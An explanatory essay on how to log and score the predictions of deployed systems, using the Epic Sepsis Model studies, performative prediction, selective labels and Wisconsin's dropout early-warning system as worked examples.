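The time it takes to learn an outcome varies widely. In the four systems that Kopanitsa studied, staff usually knew within 1 to 3 days whether a patient had gone to intensive care. Sepsis took 3 to 14 days to confirm, and a diagnosis in the outpatient clinics took 2 to 8 weeks. Suppose a system flags 100 patients in the last week of March and 20 of them will turn out to have the disease, but only 10 have a diagnosis by mid-April. If a blank counts as "no", the PPV is 10% instead of 20%. Whenever anyone checked,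 the system would seem to have got worse in its most recent weeks.

A log should never leave the outcome blank. Each entry should record that the event occurred, that it did not occur, that the outcome is not yet known, or that it can never be observed. A bank that rejects an applicant, for example, will never learn whether that applicant would have repaid the loan. Anyone scoring the system can wait for pending outcomes, but has to estimate the unobservable ones or state the range of scores they allow. Of the TREWS alerts that clinicians evaluated, 38% proved to be sepsis. With the unevaluated alerts included, the figure would be 34% if they were all false and 45% if they were all correct.

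Sometimes the organisation that knows the outcome is not the one that made the prediction. *Association of Fragmented Readmissions and Electronic Information Sharing With Discharge Destination* (Turbow, Ali and colleagues, 2023) covers 275,189 cases in which older Americans returned to hospital within 30 days of leaving it. In 31.6% of them, the patient went to a different hospital, and only 14.3% of those cases involved two hospitals known to share a network for exchanging records. A hospital that predicted readmissions and checked only its own admissions would wrongly record that nearly a third of them never happened.

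The researchers could follow patients between hospitals because they had claims from Medicare, the public insurer that covers most older Americans. A hospital could ask an insurer for the same information, but the two would have to agree on how to identify each patient. The hospital therefore has to keep its list of names and stay numbers until the outcomes are in, even though destroying it early would protect patients best.

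The same conflict affects how long to keep the log. A bank that deleted its predictions after six months, the minimum that the EU's AI Act sets for the logs of high-risk systems, would lose most of them before it knew which borrowers had defaulted. A sensible retention period starts when the outcome is known and leaves time for somebody to examine it. But old medical details in a log are a liability, and European data protection law requires organisations to hold no more personal data than they need.

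One answer is to delete different parts at different times. Solozobov's format gives each entry a retention period, and the paper suggests destroying encryption keys as one way to meet requests for erasure. A hospital could encrypt the inputs separately and destroy the key after, say, two years, which would leave the rest of the entry readable. It could still calculate PPV, AUROC and calibration from the score, threshold, version and outcome, but it could no longer investigate why a patient received a particular score or try a new model on the old cases.

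### The patients who set off no alert

The log needs an entry for every patient the system scored, including those it did not flag. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, 20 of the 100 flagged patients and 10 of the 900 unflagged ones fell ill. If 180 of the 900 had fallen ill instead, both groups would have had the same 20% rate of illness, and the hospital could have done as well by picking patients at random. A log that contained only the alerts would be identical in both cases.

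Complete logs are much larger than logs of alerts alone. The five hospitals that used TREWS screened 469,419 hospital visits, about 15 for every alert, and a system that updates its scores during a visit produces many more entries than visits. To save space, Solozobov proposes three levels of detail, with the fullest records for the riskiest decisions. The lightest level requires the final output but not the inputs or the model's score.

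Keeping less detail on unflagged patients is reasonable for most purposes, but it means that a patient the system wrongly classifies as safe gets the thinnest record, which is the one a reviewer will want most if the patient dies. Scores take almost no space, so a hospital can keep them for everyone. It could also keep full inputs for a random sample of unflagged patients, which would give reviewers at least some misses to study in detail.

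The system may also fail to produce a score. In Michigan, the live model did not run on 10 of the 356 days of the study. Among the patients whose live and recalculated scores differed most, nearly all were in hospital on many of those days. If the log has no entries for such a day, the count of misses will leave out patients who fell ill then. An entry such as "no score, data feed down" keeps them in the count.

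Patients who are missing from a dataset may differ from the rest. *Assessment of Completeness of Hospital Readmission Rates* compared two sets of records for older Americans in private Medicare plans in 2015. The set that the plans used to report how often patients returned to hospital lacked 14% of the admissions in the other set. Patients returned within 30 days after 23.6% of the missing admissions and 11.5% of the rest. The plans' reported rate was 11.7%, while the rate in the fuller records was 13.2%.

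### The audit trail around the log

The entry for stay 40817 gives a threshold of 0.15 but not the reason for it. Suppose the hospital had raised the threshold from 0.10 on 1 March, after nurses complained of too many alerts. A patient who scored 0.12 would have set off an alert in February but not in March. If that patient died, the family would want to know who approved the change and on what evidence. A reviewer would look for that in the wider audit trail.

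Ojewale and colleagues designed their audit trail for large language models, but most of it would suit the hospital too. Existing software automatically records many of the events, including the start and end of training, each evaluation, each deployment, every change of settings, and the opening and closing of incidents. The trail also records each request and response when the system is in use.

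People write the remaining entries, which record their decisions. An approval authorises something, such as a new model version or a wider rollout. A waiver permits a departure from the usual controls for a limited time or purpose. In an attestation, someone vouches for a fact, such as that the evaluation was complete. Each of these entries names the person responsible and gives the reason, the models or deployments covered, any conditions, and the supporting documents.

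These records carry the same identifiers as the technical events, so a reviewer can easily check them against what happened. Suppose the hospital's safety committee allowed the surgical wards to use the new threshold before the usual trial finished, but only until 31 March. A reviewer could list every prediction those wards received in April and see that the waiver had expired. The organisation can also make some records compulsory. In one of the paper's examples, a high-risk system must have a recorded approval before deployment.

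All events share twelve core fields: an event identifier, the time, the system, the person or program responsible, the type of event, identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment, free-form details, two hashes that make tampering detectable, and an optional signature.

None of the twelve fields records an outcome or identifies the case. The details field could hold both, but nothing in the core requires it, and two departments might record the same outcome in incompatible ways. The closest thing to an outcome is an incident. Incidents arise when somebody notices a problem, so they leave out correct predictions and unnoticed errors, and no one can calculate a PPV from them. The prototype software's component for live use stores hashes of each request and response, with an optional short preview, but a hash of a prediction doesn't help anyone check whether the prediction came true.

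This gap matters only to someone who wants to score predictions, and Ojewale and colleagues did not design the trail for that. The same gap appears in *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), an AI tool that checks systems against the EU's AI Act. It looks for six mandatory log fields: the system, the time, a reference to the input, the output, the operator and any risk flags. A company could record all six and still be unable to tell how often its system was right.

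The international guidance on AI agents from the 2026 meeting in Singapore lists outcomes alongside inputs, outputs and the agent's use of other software, but it does not define "outcome". If an agent books a hospital appointment, the outcome might be the booking system's confirmation or whether the patient saw the right doctor. The confirmation is much easier to log, and a developer who follows the guidance could reasonably record only that.

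Ojewale and colleagues' design lets each sector require extra fields, so outcomes can be added without changing its core. A hospital could create an outcome event that holds the stay number, the prediction it refers to, and the outcome's definition, source, time and status. Solozobov explains that this should be a new record because the outcome arrives after the system has sealed the original entry against tampering, and editing that entry would break the seal. The complete entry for stay 40817 would consist of at least three linked records: the prediction at 14:05, the staff's response, and the outcome that the hospital checked on 6 March. If the hospital later learned that surgeons had booked the intensive care bed before the operation, it would add a fourth record with the correction and leave the other three unchanged.

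## Why can the same log support opposite verdicts?

Even when a log has every field filled in, the people who evaluate the predictions must decide which ones to count, how to define the outcome, and whose cases to include. Those decisions can turn a good result into a bad one. For example, several research teams have evaluated the Epic Sepsis Model in different ways. The model is part of the patient records software made by Epic Systems, an American company. It gives each adult hospital patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes, and each hospital chooses the score at which staff receive an alert. Version 1 appeared in 2018 and version 2 in 2022.

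In 2021 Karandeep Singh and other researchers at the University of Michigan published an outside check of version 1. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis while setting off alerts for 18% of all patients. Epic replied that the model would probably have identified 183 patients "who otherwise might have been missed". The researchers had put such patients at only 7% of sepsis cases. The study included about 2,500 cases, and 7% of 2,500 is about 180, so both sides were almost certainly describing the same people.

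They also disagreed about the AUROC, which Epic put at 0.76 to 0.83 and the researchers at 0.63. Malcom, in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, quotes Singh, who explained that the two sides had applied different rules. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The researchers used a definition closer to the US government's and left out alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Singh did not think Epic had made a mistake in its analysis.

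### When to stop counting

The model keeps scoring patients until they leave hospital, even after they develop sepsis. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested version 1 of the model on 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, using three cut-off times. Sepsis occurred in 3,766 stays (4.9%). For each stay they took the highest score before the cut-off, then calculated PPV and sensitivity at the hospital's alert threshold, a score of 6.

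| Scores counted | AUROC | PPV | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only those before staff ordered a test or treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

In the top row, the model gets credit for noticing an illness that has already begun. Leaving out predictions made after the patient meets the criteria doesn't fully solve this, because doctors often act before then. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, staff had already ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture (a test for bacteria in the blood) or a test for lactate, which tends to rise in severe sepsis. The median order for antibiotics came 55 minutes before the patient met the criteria.

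These orders go into the patient's record, which is where the model gets its data. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 10:00 and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. Antibiotics were among version 1's inputs, so the order raises the model's score, which passes the threshold at 10:20. At 10:55 a test result completes the formal criteria. Under the middle rule, the model counts as having predicted sepsis 35 minutes early, even though the doctor suspected it 20 minutes before the alert and the alert added no new information.

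Researchers call this leakage because information about the outcome has leaked into the prediction. In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* (2024), Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, says the team suspects that some of the model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion". The results for individual orders fit this explanation. Doctors often order a blood culture when they strongly suspect sepsis, and when the researchers counted only scores from before that order, the AUROC fell to 0.53. It was almost unchanged, at 0.61, when they counted only scores from before the order for fluids, which usually came later and was placed in fewer than a third of cases.

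The AUROC may also have fallen because an earlier cut-off leaves the model with less to work on. The median patient with sepsis had 22 laboratory and medication orders on record at the first order for a sepsis test or treatment, compared with 79 when they met the criteria. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that ignored clinicians' orders and used information such as vital signs, age and past visits. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Taken at face value, this suggests that a little over half of the fall for Epic's model came from the earlier cut-off itself and the rest from leakage.

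Either way, version 1 was no use for spotting sepsis before the doctors did. At the earliest cut-off, its PPV was 5%, the same as the base rate, so staff would have done as well picking patients at random.

Kamran and colleagues also tested a less strict cut-off, counting every score up to the first order for antibiotics or fluids. The AUROC was 0.55, still only slightly better than chance. This test addresses an objection Epic could raise to the stricter cut-off, that a lactate test is not a treatment and an alert that arrives after the test but before the antibiotics might still save time.

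### Which patients had sepsis

No single test shows that a patient has sepsis, so official definitions combine signs of infection with signs of failing organs, in different ways. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues applied three of these definitions to the same predictions in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026). They trained version 2 of the model on earlier patients from nine hospitals in the north-eastern United States, then ran it in silent mode on 198,494 visits to the same hospitals.

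| Definition | Main use | Cases | AUROC | PPV | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | Official reporting on hospital quality | 2,366 | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

The model and its scores are the same in every row. An advertiser could quote the AUROC of 0.94 and a critic the PPV of 5.9%, and both figures would be correct.

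The definition under which the model does best also depends on the metric. SEP-1 gives the highest AUROC, but Sepsis-3 gives a much higher PPV, mostly because of the base rate. About two and a half times as many patients have sepsis under Sepsis-3 as under SEP-1, so a flagged patient is more likely to be one of them. The flags did nearly six times better than picking patients at random under SEP-1, about four times better under Sepsis-3 and three times better under the Adult Sepsis Event definition. The AUROCs rank the definitions in the same order.

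The definitions also place the onset of sepsis at different times. The model had less time to warn of Adult Sepsis Event cases, half of which began within 1.7 hours of the patient's arrival, compared with 5.8 hours for SEP-1.

A definition can also make the score depend on clinicians' decisions. Under both Sepsis-3 and the Adult Sepsis Event definition, cultures and antibiotics count as signs of a suspected infection. If a patient has sepsis and nobody suspects it, nobody orders either, and the log records that the patient did not have sepsis. An alert for that patient counts as a false alarm, even though a hospital would want it.

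### Counting patients or counting alerts

A patient who stays a week receives hundreds of scores. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, compared two ways of handling these scores. They used 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals, where version 2 was running in silent mode without local training. They set the alert threshold at 25, which Epic suggests for a first evaluation.

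Most medical studies count each stay once. Tuttle and colleagues used the highest score from the eight hours before sepsis began for the 1,049 stays with sepsis, and the highest score from the whole stay for the others. This gave an AUROC of 0.86 and a PPV of 14.5%, or about six false alerts for every true one.

They then scored the predictions as staff would have seen them. Starting two hours after admission, they went through each stay hour by hour, took the highest score from the previous two hours, and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. The AUROC averaged over the hours was 0.62. The PPV was about 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one.

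Suppose a patient develops sepsis on the fifth evening of a stay. The model raises a false alarm on each of the first three days, then a correct alert three hours before the sepsis begins. Counting by stay treats this patient as a pure success because it includes only the last eight hours before the sepsis, which leaves out the false alarms. A nurse on the first day could not have known when those eight hours would fall.

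Short stays among patients without sepsis also make the per-stay figures look better. Half of these patients left within 4.7 hours, which gave the model little time to raise a false alarm. The hourly method compares patients who have been in hospital for the same length of time. After the first few hours, many people with minor complaints have gone home, and it is harder to distinguish sepsis among the patients ill enough to stay.

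Counting by stay can also make a model look worse. In Kamran and colleagues' data, half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours, while half of the patients without it stayed for more than 86 hours. The patients without sepsis therefore had far more time to receive one high score, and the AUROC of 0.62 is probably lower as a result.

Hospitals often let staff mute alerts temporarily, so Tuttle and colleagues also simulated muting the model for eight hours after each alert. The AUROC fell to 0.53, close to chance. Patients who go on to develop sepsis often set off false alarms early in their stay, and those alarms then block later, better-timed ones. If sepsis begins at nine in the evening, an alert at noon is an hour too early to count as correct. It also mutes the model until eight, which leaves only one hour for a correct alert to reach staff.

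The fall to 0.62 may be larger than most hospitals would see. Dutta and colleagues also scored individual predictions with the same eight-hour window, and found an AUROC of 0.84 under Sepsis-3. Their model had local training, unlike Tuttle and colleagues' model. The hour-by-hour averaging may also have lowered the Boston figure.

The false alarms are harder to dispute. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, studied version 2 in four American health systems that had each trained it on local patients. They estimate that staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. The number drops to between 4 and 8 if an alert counts as correct when sepsis begins at any later point in the stay.

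The right unit of counting depends on what the hospital does with an alert. If a flagged patient goes on a watch list until discharge, counting by stay is reasonable. If a nurse has to walk to the bedside for every alert, the hospital needs to know how many of those walks will be wasted.

### The same model in different hospitals

Wong and colleagues used the Sepsis-3 definition for all 227,091 visits across the four health systems. They set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of the cases they counted.

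| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Sepsis cases excluded | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

MetroHealth has the best AUROC, but an alert in Oregon is more likely to be right, mainly because sepsis is more than three times as common in Oregon. The thresholds vary just as much. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch well under 60% of its sepsis cases.

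Part of the variation comes from differences between the hospitals' patients. Wong and colleagues think the model is better at recognising sepsis that starts outside the hospital than sepsis that develops during a stay. At Emory, 72% of cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% in Michigan. Michigan and Oregon contributed only large specialist hospitals, whose patients tend to have more complicated illnesses. Version 1 had a similar weakness. Its AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals in one study, and the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that it did worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common.

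A hospital can also raise its AUROC by counting more healthy people. In Dutta and colleagues' study, 68% of visits ended with the patient going home from the emergency department, and fewer than 0.3% of those visits involved sepsis. Such patients are easy to rank below someone seriously ill. The AUROC under the Sepsis-3 definition was 0.89 for all visits but 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department. A buyer comparing two hospitals' figures should first check whether both counted the people sent home.

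The last row of the table shows how many cases the rule left out. Epic advises hospitals to ignore version 2's scores in a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet, because those scores are unreliable. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. In Michigan, these patients were 30% of all sepsis cases, and counting them as misses would lower the model's sensitivity from 60% to 42%. Excluding them is fair when testing the model's scores, but a hospital that wants to know what share of its sepsis cases the alerts will catch needs to count them.

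### Version 2 and Epic's replies

Some comparisons are still meaningful despite these choices. When the four health systems switched to version 2, version 1 kept running in the background, so Wong and colleagues could score both on the same patients under the same rule. Version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its PPV from 7% to 14%. Version 2 did better at every site and every threshold.

Version 2 also largely passed the test that version 1 had failed in Michigan. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, its AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90. Dutta and colleagues found little or no fall in AUROC with a cutoff at cultures or antibiotics, but under Sepsis-3, a cutoff at the first lactate order lowered it from 0.89 to 0.75. Version 2's inputs still include the medicines that patients receive, so doctors' decisions can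 influence its scores.

According to Wong and colleagues, the redesign addressed faults that outsiders had found in version 1, including its use of antibiotics as an input, its reliance on non-clinical outcomes, and its poor results outside the hospitals where Epic developed it. But the outside checks may not have prompted the redesign. *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that Epic began work on the new model in February 2021, four months before the first Michigan study was published. Epic also told the publication that sepsis has no universally accepted definition, and that doctors from leading hospitals had helped it choose Sepsis-3 for the new model.

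In 2021 Epic also said that the Michigan researchers had set the threshold too low for doctors and nurses on the wards, and that a higher one would have produced fewer false alarms. That is true, but a higher threshold would also have missed more cases, and the AUROC of 0.63 does not depend on the threshold. The researchers' threshold of 6 was within the range Epic recommended.

In 2024 Epic responded to Kamran and colleagues by citing patient outcomes instead of performance scores such as AUROC. A spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that studies of the same model in clinical use had found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis, and antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner. This is a reasonable answer, since hospitals buy the model to help patients, but the evidence is mixed. The 44% comes from a study that compared patients before and after a hospital introduced the alerts. Dutta and colleagues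 consider it open to serious bias, because it relied on billing codes and because staff who are looking harder for sepsis will find more mild cases, which lowers the death rate even if treatment stays the same. Kamran and colleagues cite another study that found no improvement in the time to antibiotics.

Stronger support comes from MetroHealth, which reported that emergency patients whose clinicians could see the warnings received antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital than patients given usual care. That study came out before version 2, so even a model with poor scores may have helped patients in a hospital that organised its staff around the alerts.

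*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies of Epic's sepsis model and found an AUROC of 0.65. In its most recent reply, Epic told TechTarget, a technology news publisher, that the review mostly covered its first-generation models, and that researchers had since validated the current sepsis model in four health systems. This is a fair point about sepsis, because all three studies tested version 1. But Wong and colleagues report that more than 100 organisations were still using that version in August 2025.

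### Choosing the rule before the results

Patel and colleagues registered their methods publicly in advance, so readers can check whether they changed their approach after seeing the results. But they could not control how earlier researchers had scored the model. Kamran and colleagues had published AUROCs of 0.87, 0.62 and 0.47 for the same hospital. Patel and colleagues used 0.62 in their review, but they could have accurately quoted either of the others.

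A hospital can avoid this problem by writing down its scoring rule before it installs a prediction system and before it knows any outcomes. The rule should state which patients count, how the outcome is defined, when the scoring period ends, whether to score each stay or each alert, and the longest time allowed between a prediction and the outcome. It should also set the threshold, the baseline and the lowest acceptable result. If the hospital waits until the results are in, the vendor will have a reason to prefer 0.87 and a sceptical doctor will have a reason to prefer 0.47. Each can make a sensible argument for the preferred figure without being dishonest.

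The best guide to these choices is the decision the alerts are meant to improve. A hospital that wants nurses on its general wards to start sepsis treatment sooner should leave out people who go home from the emergency department, end the measurement period at the first order for a sepsis test or treatment, and count each alert a nurse would receive after muting. A hospital that wants a list of patients for a specialist team to review each morning could reasonably count by stay and accept more false alarms. Epic made a similar point in 2021 when it said a rapid response team and a ward doctor need different thresholds.

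A rule fixed in advance can still be a bad rule. Epic could have announced its original method before testing version 1, and the method would still have given the model credit for flagging sepsis when clinicians did. Medical definitions also change, and an updated version of the Adult Sepsis Event definition is already under consideration. A hospital should therefore be free to try new ways of scoring its log. Kamran and colleagues could do this with their earliest cut-off because their hospital had stored the time of every score and order. The hospital should report any new results next to the score under the original rule, and identify the analyses it added after seeing the outcomes.

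## What if the prediction changes the outcome, or the outcome is never seen?

Unlike a rain forecast, a hospital's warning about an illness is meant to help staff prevent it. When they succeed, the log records a false alarm. A prediction is performative if it changes the outcome it is about, usually because someone acts on it.

Juan Perdomo and three colleagues introduced the term in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They propose judging a model by its average error on the cases that arise once people are using it. A developer can lower that error either by predicting better or by building a model whose predictions push people towards the predicted outcome, so a low error doesn't prove that the model predicts well.

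### Warnings that prevent what they predict

*Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of an epidemic. A forecast of rapid spread may lead health authorities to take drastic action, and if the action works, the forecast looks wrong. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, describe the same effect with models that estimate a patient's chance of returning to hospital soon after discharge. A high estimate prompts follow-up care, which may prevent the return.

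The effect on the scores can be large. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, 20 of the 100 flagged patients fell ill, as did 10 of the other 900. Suppose staff start treating flagged patients early and prevent half of the 20 illnesses. The PPV drops from 20% to 10%, the sensitivity from 67% to 50%, and the AUROC from 0.79 to 0.70. If they prevented 19 of the 20, the AUROC would be about 0.5, no better than guessing. A hospital board that saw only these figures might well switch the system off.

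A vendor whose system guesses at random can use the same argument and describe every false alarm as a prevented illness. Readers can use the log to tell the two apart only if it also records what people did, which is why the Plainfield test needed patrol data.

### Forecasts that come true because people act on them

A pessimistic forecast can also bring about the outcome it predicts. Fybish and Susnjak's example is a model that estimates a patient's chance of dying. If the estimate is high, doctors may replace life-saving treatment with supportive care, and the patient then dies. The prediction then looks correct in the log, even if treatment would have saved the patient.

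*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical case involving ECMO, a treatment in which a machine outside the body adds oxygen to the patient's blood. ECMO is expensive and risky, so a hospital might offer it only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. If the prediction model puts patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant below that line, none of them receives ECMO, and their survival may get worse as a result. If ECMO later improved enough to help these patients, the hospital would have no recent results from treating them with it, and so no way to find out from its own data.

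Some of these patients would have died anyway. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* points out that a prediction can change how an outcome comes about without changing the outcome itself, as when it leads doctors to withdraw treatment that could not have saved the patient. The prediction still prevents doctors from learning from the case, because the record looks the same as that of a patient who would have lived with treatment.

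Similarly, if a credit model rates a borrower as likely to default, the bank may charge a higher interest rate, and the larger payments may then cause the default.

### A harmful model with a rising score

A model that harms patients can still score well, according to van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. In their terms, a model can be both self-fulfilling, meaning that its AUROC stays the same or rises once doctors use it to decide on treatment, and harmful, meaning that some group of patients does worse than under the earlier treatment policy.

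Their example is a hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, and experts advise giving it to fewer people. The hospital decides to reserve it for those likely to live longest, so researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so they get low scores and the hospital stops treating them. But in this example only fast-growing tumours respond to radiotherapy, so the hospital now treats only the patients who gain nothing from it.

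Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind, before and after the change.

| | Survivors among 100 with slow tumours | Survivors among 100 with fast tumours | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone treated | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| Only slow tumours treated | 60 | 25 | 0.68 |

At first, there are 100 survivors and 100 deaths, which makes 10,000 pairs of a survivor and a patient who died. The survivor has the higher score in 3,600 pairs, and 4,800 are ties, which count as half, so the AUROC is 0.60. After the change, there are 85 survivors and 115 deaths, which makes 9,775 pairs. The survivor has the higher score in 4,500 of them, and 4,275 are ties, so the AUROC is 0.68. The AUROC rose because the 15 additional deaths were all in the group with the worse forecast.

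Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that such models exist under three assumptions: the hospital treated either everyone or no one before it used the model, it treats only some patients afterwards, and the mix of patients stays the same. They also simplify the model to use a single yes-or-no fact about each patient, such as whether the tumour grows fast.

With only two groups, the new policy changes the treatment of just one. The AUROC rises if the two groups' survival rates move further apart and falls if they move closer together. Taking an effective treatment away from the group with the worse forecast must move the rates further apart. This happens however well the model predicted beforehand, so a high AUROC in earlier tests doesn't rule out harm.

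It also means that a rise or fall in the AUROC can be good or bad news, depending on whom the hospital treated before.

| Treated before the model | Treated with the model | If the AUROC rose | If the AUROC fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Only patients with good forecasts | Harm | Benefit |
| No one | Only patients with good forecasts | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone | Only patients with bad forecasts | Benefit | Harm |
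| No one | Only patients with bad forecasts | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy model belongs in the top row, and a typical early-warning system in the bottom one. Real hospitals rarely fit either row exactly, because doctors usually treated some patients and not others before the model was introduced. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend the table only for checking models that hospitals have already introduced without a proper trial. In their simulations, harmful models appeared even with ordinary treatment effects, and some of them gained more than 0.1 in AUROC.

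The harm does worsen the model's calibration. If the model predicted survival chances of 60% and 40% for the two groups, it was perfectly calibrated while everyone received radiotherapy. Once radiotherapy is no longer given to everyone, only 25% of the patients with fast tumours survive, so the model's 40% prediction is too high.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a more general result. If a model is well calibrated on past data and stays so after doctors start using it to choose treatments, it hasn't changed patients' outcomes. For any kind of patient, the change in the survival rate equals the change in the share treated multiplied by the effect of the treatment. If the model is still well calibrated, the survival rate hasn't changed, so either the hospital treats these patients as it did before or the treatment doesn't affect their survival.

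A hospital whose warning system is still perfectly calibrated after a year should therefore ask whether anyone is acting on the warnings. Poor calibration is harder to interpret. If staff prevent half of the illnesses among patients given a 20% risk, only 10% will fall ill, but a change in the mix of patients could produce the same gap. Real models also give the same score to many different kinds of patient, so gains for some can hide losses for others.

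Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore criticize American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI for focusing mostly on predictive performance. They want hospitals to monitor changes in treatment and patient outcomes as well.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

In *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), Himabindu Lakkaraju, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues named the difficulty a bank has in scoring predictions about applicants it rejects. Labels are selective when a decision determines which outcomes people can observe. In one of the paper's examples, a court learns whether a defendant would fail to appear only if the judge releases the defendant on bail.

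Suppose a bank receives 1,000 loan applications. Its model predicts that 300 applicants will default, and the bank rejects them all. It lends to the other 700, and 35 of them default. The bank knows that 5% of its approved borrowers defaulted, but it can't calculate the model's PPV, because it has no outcome for anyone the model flagged. Depending on how many of the 300 would have defaulted, the PPV could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, and the sensitivity anywhere from 0% to about 90%.

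Estimating the missing outcomes from similar applicants who got loans would be risky. Suppose loan officers usually reject people with low incomes, but make an exception for those who bring a letter from a new employer. Most of these borrowers repay. If the log doesn't mention the letters, low-income applicants will look like safe borrowers, and a model trained on the log will recommend lending to people the officers had good reason to refuse.

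Lakkaraju and colleagues' solution, called contraction, relies on some decision-makers being more lenient than others. For example, two loan officers might each see 100 similar applicants. The lenient officer approves 90, of whom 18 default, and the strict officer approves 70, of whom 10 default. The bank takes the lenient officer's 90 loans, whose outcomes it knows, and removes the 20 with the model's highest risk scores. If only 7 of the remaining 70 defaulted, the model did better than the strict officer with the same number of approvals.

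The method doesn't require guesses about rejected applicants, but it works only if officers differ in leniency and see similar applicants. It also gives no information about the ten applicants whom even the lenient officer refused. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-Makers* extends the idea and finds that differences between decision-makers give an exact answer only under certain conditions and otherwise give a range.

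D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains why this problem is so common. Organisations want to evaluate a new system before they trust it with serious decisions, but the only data they have come from the decisions they hope to improve. Once they adopt the system, its decisions determine which outcomes they see. Fybish and Susnjak warn that in extreme cases whole groups of people can disappear from the data used to train later models.

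### Accurate warnings in Wisconsin's schools

Wisconsin's Department of Public Instruction ran a Dropout Early Warning System from 2012 to 2023. The system used more than 40 facts about each middle school pupil, including test scores and family income, to estimate the chance of finishing high school on time, and labelled the pupil's risk of dropping out as low, moderate or high. The department advised schools to attend to high-risk pupils first but did not require them to.

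In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) compared the predictions for about 215,000 pupils with what happened to them. The system ranked pupils well, with an AUROC of 0.80. About 97% of pupils labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labelled moderate-risk and under 70% of those labelled high-risk.

A high-risk label was supposed to bring a pupil extra help, so the researchers argue that it should have been a "self-negating prophecy" and made graduation more likely. High-risk pupils were more likely to drop out to begin with, so the researchers compared only pupils just above and just below the cut-off for the label, a method called regression discontinuity design. A pupil was labelled high-risk if the predicted chance of graduating, plus a margin of about 3 percentage points, was below 78.5%.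 Pupils close to that line were almost identical apart from the label, so a sudden difference in graduation rates there would probably be due to the label.

The high-risk label appeared to raise the graduation rate by about 5 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 2 points to a rise of nearly 12. The moderate label appeared to add about 2 points compared with the low one, but the interval was equally inconclusive. Only 1,888 pupils were close enough to the high-risk cut-off to be useful, which explains much of the uncertainty.

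These results do not show that the system failed. The true effect could be large, since five points is roughly the gap in graduation rates between a somewhat below-average Wisconsin school and a very good one. The method also measures the label's effect only on pupils near the cut-off, and pupils at much higher risk may have gained more or less. But after nearly a decade of predictions, the state could not tell whether its warnings had helped anyone graduate.

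The system was poorly calibrated, consistently predicting lower graduation rates than the schools achieved. Effective warnings would produce a gap in that direction, but this one was too big for the warnings to be a likely explanation. White pupils with scores of around 35%, for example, graduated about 80% of the time. Non-White pupils with the same graduation rate had scores of about 60%, so a school that started with the lowest scores would have helped the White pupils first, although both groups were at equal risk.

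The benefit may be unclear because schools lacked the guidance and money to turn a warning into useful help. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that nobody systematically recorded what schools did in response to the scores. Website records show that about two-thirds of districts regularly looked at the scores, but not whether a pupil then got a tutor, a meeting with a counsellor or no help.

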